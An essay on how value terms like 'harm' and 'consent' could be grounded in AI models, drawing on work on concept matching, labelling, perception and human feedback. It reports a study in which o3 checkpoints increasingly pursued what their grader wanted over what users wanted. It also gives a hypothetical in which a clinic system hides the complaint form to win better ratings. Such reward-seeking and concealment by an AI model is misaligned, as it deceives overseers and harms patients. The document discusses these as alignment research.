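| forbidden | 2 | 120 |
| forbidden and permitted | 2 | 24 |
| harm | 1 | 120 |
| harm and forbidden | 1 | 24 |
| Any five terms | 1 | 1 |

The table also assumes that the reader has narrowed the candidates to the right six. With 100 candidates and changeable relations, two anchors would leave 98 × 97 × 96 × 95 possibilities, or about 87 million. Anchoring the relations would help much more, for instance by showing the reader real cases in which a refusal overrode a benefit. Adding a sentence about what "overrides" refers to would be what Putnam called "just more theory."

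An anchor for "harm" also rules out the airport, because fog isn't harm. But it doesn't rule out every other subject. Harming a patient, or treating one who has refused, counts towards having to pay damages, while benefit and consent count against it. "Forbidden" could therefore refer to being liable for damages and "permitted" to not being liable, even if the other four terms had the right referents. These would be the wrong referents, because a permitted act can still create liability. For example, a firm that has a permit to blast rock may still have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall. Ruling out this interpretation requires an anchor for either "forbidden" or "permitted", even though these verdicts are the least useful terms to anchor against symmetries.

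### How much one known pair helps

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) measured the effect of a single anchor. Its program, ABSURDIST, matches two people's concepts using only the distances among each person's own concepts. In the simulations, one person's concepts were random points on a plane, and the other's were copies of those points, each moved slightly at random.

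The program gives every possible pair a score between 0 and 1. A pair's score rises if its two members lie at similar distances from other concepts that already seem to match. It falls if either member also scores highly with a different concept. The program updates all the scores together, so progress in matching one pair helps it match others.

With 15 concepts and a fairly high level of random movement, the program matched 31% of them correctly. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair the highest possible score at the start. If this had helped only that pair, accuracy could have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1) / 15, or 35.6%. It rose well above that, and the additional gain was generally larger in larger systems.

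In another simulation, Goldstone and Rogosky let the program compare concepts directly across the two systems, as if two people could compare the size and brightness of the things they had in mind. Relations alone worked better than direct comparisons alone, and an equal mixture of the two worked best. The researchers conclude that relations and external ties strengthen each other. They also note that matching Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's doesn't show what either concept corresponds to in the world.

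### Teaching a language model a few directions

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with models trained only on text. They represented each direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner stood for northeast. They showed a model labelled grids for some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and asked it to name others, such as south, west and southwest.

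An evenly spaced compass with eight directions has 16 symmetries. Anchoring north leaves two, because the eastern directions can still swap with the western ones. Anchoring south as well would not rule out that swap, but anchoring east would. The examples therefore contained enough information to identify every direction, provided the model knew how the directions are related.

A model could also succeed by remembering similar grids from its training text. To test for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the labels, so that "north" might stand for east and "east" for south. This preserved the relations among the labels but made memorised answers wrong. They also scrambled the labels, which destroyed the relations. They ran the same tests with colours, each given as the three numbers computers use to specify it. The model saw six basic colours and 57 shades from one region, such as the reds, and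 had to name colours outside that region.

The table gives the results for GPT-3, the largest model tested.

| Task | Usual labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught directions, first answer correct | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Untaught directions, one of three answers correct | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Untaught colours, first answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Untaught colours, one of three answers correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |

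Guessing among the eight directions would be right about 13% of the time. The scoring for colours was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so these percentages are out of date, but the comparison between rotated and scrambled labels is still informative. GPT-3 did about as well with rotated labels as with the usual ones, which suggests that it used relations learned from text to extend whatever anchors it received.

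The same ability can spread a mistake. A model that learns "north" from a grid where the word is wrongly applied to east will tend to put "south" in the west. Similarly, if training ties "harm" to complaints, a model that relies on benefit being the opposite of harm may come to treat praise as a sign of benefit. Its value terms would still fit together as well as before, so checking the relations among them would not reveal the error.

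### Learning words from 21 known ones

*Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts* (Aho, Roads and Love, 2023) cites a finding that 60% to 70% of the concrete nouns adults say to children aren't about the child's current surroundings or activity. The paper asks whether children could still work out what these nouns refer to from the words they already know. For example, a child who knows "car" and "apple" might infer which of two new objects is a truck, because people talk about trucks and cars in similar contexts and see them in similar scenes.

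The test used simulated learners, not children. Each learner had one set of vectors for words and another for objects in photographs, and for some concepts it knew which word went with which object. It then received two new words and two new objects. Of the two possible pairings, it chose the one in which the distances to known concepts agreed better across the two sets.

With 21 known concepts, the learners chose correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp reported about 90% with 83 known concepts. Learners did better when their known concepts followed the order in which children typically learn words than when the concepts were chosen at random. The early words had many close neighbours, and Aho and colleagues found that short distances between concepts varied less when they retrained the vectors. So it matters which terms have anchors, as it did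 with "harm" and "forbidden".

Choosing correctly between two pairings 80% of the time is a much weaker result than naming 80% of all objects correctly. Two concepts chosen at random are also usually quite different. Telling harm from benefit may be more like telling pears from apples, which Roads and Love could swap in their 2019 study with very little loss of fit.

### Newer methods need fewer pairs

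Newer work has gone from a few hundred nouns to tens of thousands of photographs and captions. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) divides the vectors for photographs and for captions into clusters, matches the clusters by their relations to one another, and uses the result as a first guess. It then alternates between pairing individual photographs with captions and finding the rotation that best aligns the pairs. Any known pairs are used at both stages.

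The measure is the share of other items that the method ranks ahead of the correct match, so 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5. Without any known pairs, the method averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of models. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million photographs with their captions, scored 0.0006. The method's matches were therefore far better than chance but mostly coarse, with the right kind of scene and often the wrong details.

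Known pairs helped most when there were fewer than 100. With up to 20 pairs, this method's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. Competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to do as well as this method did with none, except for one that never did as well. *SOTAlign* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can recover a meaningful match from very few pairs, and *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) uses about 100 to 500.

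More relations can sometimes replace anchors. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines the vectors from seven vision models that process the same photographs, and those from three language models that process the same captions, before matching photographs with captions. Matching one vision model with one language model at a time failed in 68 of 105 attempts. An attempt counted as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the correct one. Matching with the combined vectors never failed. For one difficult combination, matching with the combined vectors had an error of 0.0198 with no known photograph-caption pairs, slightly better than the 0.0227 that one-at-a-time matching reached with 1,000 pairs.

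Known pairs are still useful for checking the result. Yin and colleagues note that the score their method maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two systems are similar enough to match. A few known pairs, kept out of the matching as a test, would expose many failures. This test would be especially useful for value terms, because swapping opposites could fit well and still reverse every instruction.

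All these experiments use pairs that are easy to obtain, since anyone can see that a photograph shows a truck. It is harder to fix what "harm" and "consent" refer to, and the available methods link these words to different things.

### Labelled cases

The most direct method is for people to label cases as harm or not harm, and as consent or not consent. Labels can remove a symmetry that no amount of further structure would remove. In the self-driving car example from Marconato and colleagues, the rule for stopping treats pedestrians and red lights alike. A single photograph of a pedestrian with no red light in view, labelled "pedestrian", rules out an exact swap of the two concepts.

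For consent, the choice of cases matters more than their number. If everyone in the labelled cases consented exactly when they signed a form, even a million labels could not separate consenting from signing. If the two differ in one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such case. Deliberately including one signature obtained by threats, labelled as not consent, would rule out "signing" as the meaning. The model might still learn that consent means signing without a visible threat, so further cases should include hidden threats, spoken agreement and people who sign without understanding the form.

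A label's accuracy depends on what the labeller knows. A labeller who doesn't know that someone signed because of a threat made a week earlier will label the signature as consent, and the model will learn that mistake. If the cases are written descriptions, the labels connect "consent" only with other words, such as "threat" and "understood". Those connections can fix what "consent" refers to if the other words already have referents, but they can't give referents to a whole language at once.

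### Perception

Perception can connect representations to objects without relying on descriptions. In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue that it must do so at some point, because explaining one representation by another never connects either to the world. They look for a causal process that picks out an object before the observer has classified it.

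Raftopoulos and Müller's main evidence is an experiment in which people follow several moving objects among other identical ones. Colour and shape can't distinguish the objects, so people must track each one by its path through space and time. Raftopoulos and Müller think the visual system in effect opens a file for each object and adds a description later. When somebody says "that", attention has already connected the word with one particular thing.

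This could explain how a word gets tied to a wound or an injured person. It doesn't explain why "harm" applies to the injury in particular, since someone who points at a burned hand also points at a hand, a colour and a person in distress. Seeing several harms that have little else in common would narrow the possibilities. Consent is harder to ground because it isn't an object with a path through space. Raftopoulos and Müller explicitly leave aside concepts that we can't ground in experience, and suggest only that a speaker can build on concepts that we can ground.

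A model may learn more about consent from conversation than from cameras. When a user types "No, don't send it", the model receives an actual refusal, not a report of one. Even the octopus tapping the telegraph cable in Bender and Koller's thought experiment would intercept real refusals, though it would never encounter a coconut. So a conversation can contain some of what "refusal" and "consent" refer to, though it can't contain a broken leg. But it doesn't show whether someone was threatening the user, so the outward sign is again the most accessible part of consent.

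### Causal and historical contact

A model could also be in contact with harm through the people who wrote about it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about anything outside it, and call this the *vector grounding problem*. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* explains, they distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation with what it stands for.
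- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it with perception and movement.
- *Relational grounding* consists of its relations to other representations.
- *Communicative grounding* is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words with stored knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, and that it doesn't require sensorimotor grounding, so a model wouldn't need a camera. On their account, it would need an internal state that carries information about the world, and a history of selection that gave the state the function of carrying that information.

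For "harm", the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People get hurt, they and others write about it, and training on their writing changes the model's internal states, which then carry some information about harm. The states also carry information about complaints, lawsuits and newspaper coverage, because these leave traces in text too. The second condition has to select among them, and, as in Iwan Williams's account of a system's task, which one it selects depends on what training rewarded.

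The history of the word "harm" in public use may independently fix what the word refers to, but it doesn't help a model recognise an unreported injury.

### Acting and seeing the results

Action can separate things that always occur together in what a model observes. A learner that only watches might see that people who sign a form go on to cooperate, but be unable to tell whether the signature or the willingness matters. A learner that can act might offer people who have signed a private chance to withdraw without penalty, which would often be the right thing to do anyway. Anyone who accepts had signed but was not willing to go ahead.

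Code offers an especially clear result, because a program either runs or fails. The results of harmful advice are rarely as clear. A bad dose may take years to show its effects, and the patient may never connect the illness with the advice. A model also can't learn what harms people by experimenting on them. It could practise in a simulation, but somebody has to program the simulated injuries, so the results would tie "harm" to the programmer's idea of harm. Records of past accidents avoid this problem but don't let the model intervene.

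Acting also doesn't determine which result the model learns to pursue. A system that schedules surgeries might receive data on recovery times, cancellations and complaints. If its training rewards fewer complaints, its actions will connect its internal states with complaints very reliably. If the developers want it to pursue something else, they have to decide what to measure.

### Human feedback

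Feedback from people seems to solve this, since a person can judge harm directly instead of counting complaints. Developers commonly train models on these judgements, or on grades from a second model trained to imitate them. Each rating ties an answer to a person's judgement and, if that judgement is correct, to harm or its absence.

A model trained this way might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to do what earns a high grade. The two usually go together, so its ordinary behaviour won't show which it has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated them by teaching versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, that their grader wanted one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the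 grader wanted.

The run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how far a released model would favour its grader. It also concerns what the models aimed at, not what their words referred to. A model that seeks reward may still understand what users want and use "harm" correctly in conversation. But the result undermines the assumption that more feedback always ties a model more closely to the intended target. Further training moved these models towards the source of the reward, and towards the intended target only as long as the two agreed.

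If the internal state that guides a model's conduct came to track whatever the grader marks down, instead of harm, ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it, because they have graders too. Højmark and colleagues found a way to detect the difference by making the model believe that the grader and the user disagree. Testers could do the same with a value term, for example by teaching a model that its grader ignores harm to people outside the conversation and seeing whether the model then ignores it too.

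### The pointers problem

Even an honest and careful grader judges from limited evidence. John Wentworth describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people value things in their own model of the world, not the observations from which they infer those things. A parent wants a child to be safe, and a reassuring text message matters only as evidence of that.

Let Z stand for the things a person cares about, such as whether patients are harmed, and let O stand for what the person observes. The person's values are a function u(Z). Since the person can't see Z directly, the best rating they can give is an estimate:

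$$r(O) = \mathbb{E}[u(Z) \mid O].$$

The expectation uses the person's beliefs about how O depends on Z. A system that maximises r(O) can succeed either by improving Z or by changing what the person sees.

Suppose a treatment harms 20% of patients, 80% of those harmed complain, and nobody else does. A doctor who knows these figures will put the probability that a patient who hasn't complained was harmed at 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. If the system running the clinic then makes the complaint form impossible to find, no patient complains, and a doctor who doesn't know why will estimate a 5% chance of harm for each of them, although the true figure is still 20%. Each estimate is reasonable given the doctor's evidence, but rating the system by these estimates rewards it for hiding the form.

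More observations make this harder but don't change the form of the problem, because the doctor still has to infer harm from them. Training on the doctor's ratings therefore isn't enough. The system has to identify which part of its own model of the world corresponds to Z in the doctor's, and aim at that. This requires matching two conceptual systems, and the experiments with photographs and captions give some hope that relations can help.

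But the two models may divide the world differently. A doctor may think of "the patient's wishes" as one thing, while the system's model contains many separate tendencies, some of which conflict. People can also care about something that doesn't exist, such as the approval of a ghost. In that case even perfect matching won't find a referent, and someone has to decide what would count as respecting the person's values.

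### Cases that no anchor covers

Even if all these methods worked, and a model's use of "consent" agreed with people's judgements in every case they had considered, this would not settle how the term applies to new cases. Suppose cases differ in ten yes-or-no respects, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. If people had settled 1,000 of these, there would still be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to classify the other 24 as consent or not consent.

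Most of these divisions are absurd, and a learner that prefers simple or natural concepts will ignore them. Relations to other terms rule out more of them. For example, if the model knows that nobody consents to something while refusing it, then any new case of open refusal does not count as consent. But several sensible divisions often remain. Many people now let an AI assistant book travel or accept terms for them. If the assistant accepts a clause that its user would have rejected, one could say that the user consented by delegating the task, or that nobody can consent to a clause they don't know about. Both answers fit the older cases of signatures, threats and misunderstandings, because none of those cases involved such an assistant.

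If words pick out objective kinds, the older cases may already determine whether a value term applies to a new case, even if nobody knows the answer yet. This may be true of some harms, such as poisoning, where medicine can discover what the clear cases have in common. Even then, the model has to find the answer, and an undiscovered fact can't correct its behaviour. The model does better if it can recognise that a case is new and ask the user. The user's answers can then help ground the term after training, though only in cases where the model notices that it needs help.

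### When human use is unsettled

An anchor can't make a term more definite than the human judgements it comes from. "Harm" is *vague*, meaning it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. A broken leg is a harm and a passing itch isn't, but nobody can say exactly how much pain, lasting how long, counts as harm. "Harm" is also *contested*, since people who agree about all the facts can still apply different standards to them. For instance, they may agree on how much money an old bakery has lost to a new one but disagree about whether the old one has been harmed.

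A model should not be confident either way about a borderline case, so more precise training labels could make its concept less like ours. Where people have rival standards, the labels depend on who gives them. Lawyers and ordinary people would disagree about whether the customer consented when a clerk deceived them about reward points, so a model trained on lawyers' labels would learn a different concept of consent from one trained on everyone else's.

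The usual ways of collecting labels conceal both. Suppose that 60% of people would call some case a harm, and that developers ask three people at random and record the majority view. They will record "harm" about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so among many similar cases, about a third will be labelled "not harm". A developer might mistake this for careless labelling and collect more opinions until the labels agreed. With 101 people per case, nearly all the labels would be "harm", and the training data would no longer show that four people in ten disagree.

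Developers could instead record how opinions divide and train the model to predict the division. The model would then more accurately represent how people use "harm", including where they disagree. It would still need a policy for cases that divide people 60 to 40. It might avoid the act, ask the person affected or follow the majority, and people who agree about the percentages can disagree about which of these is right.
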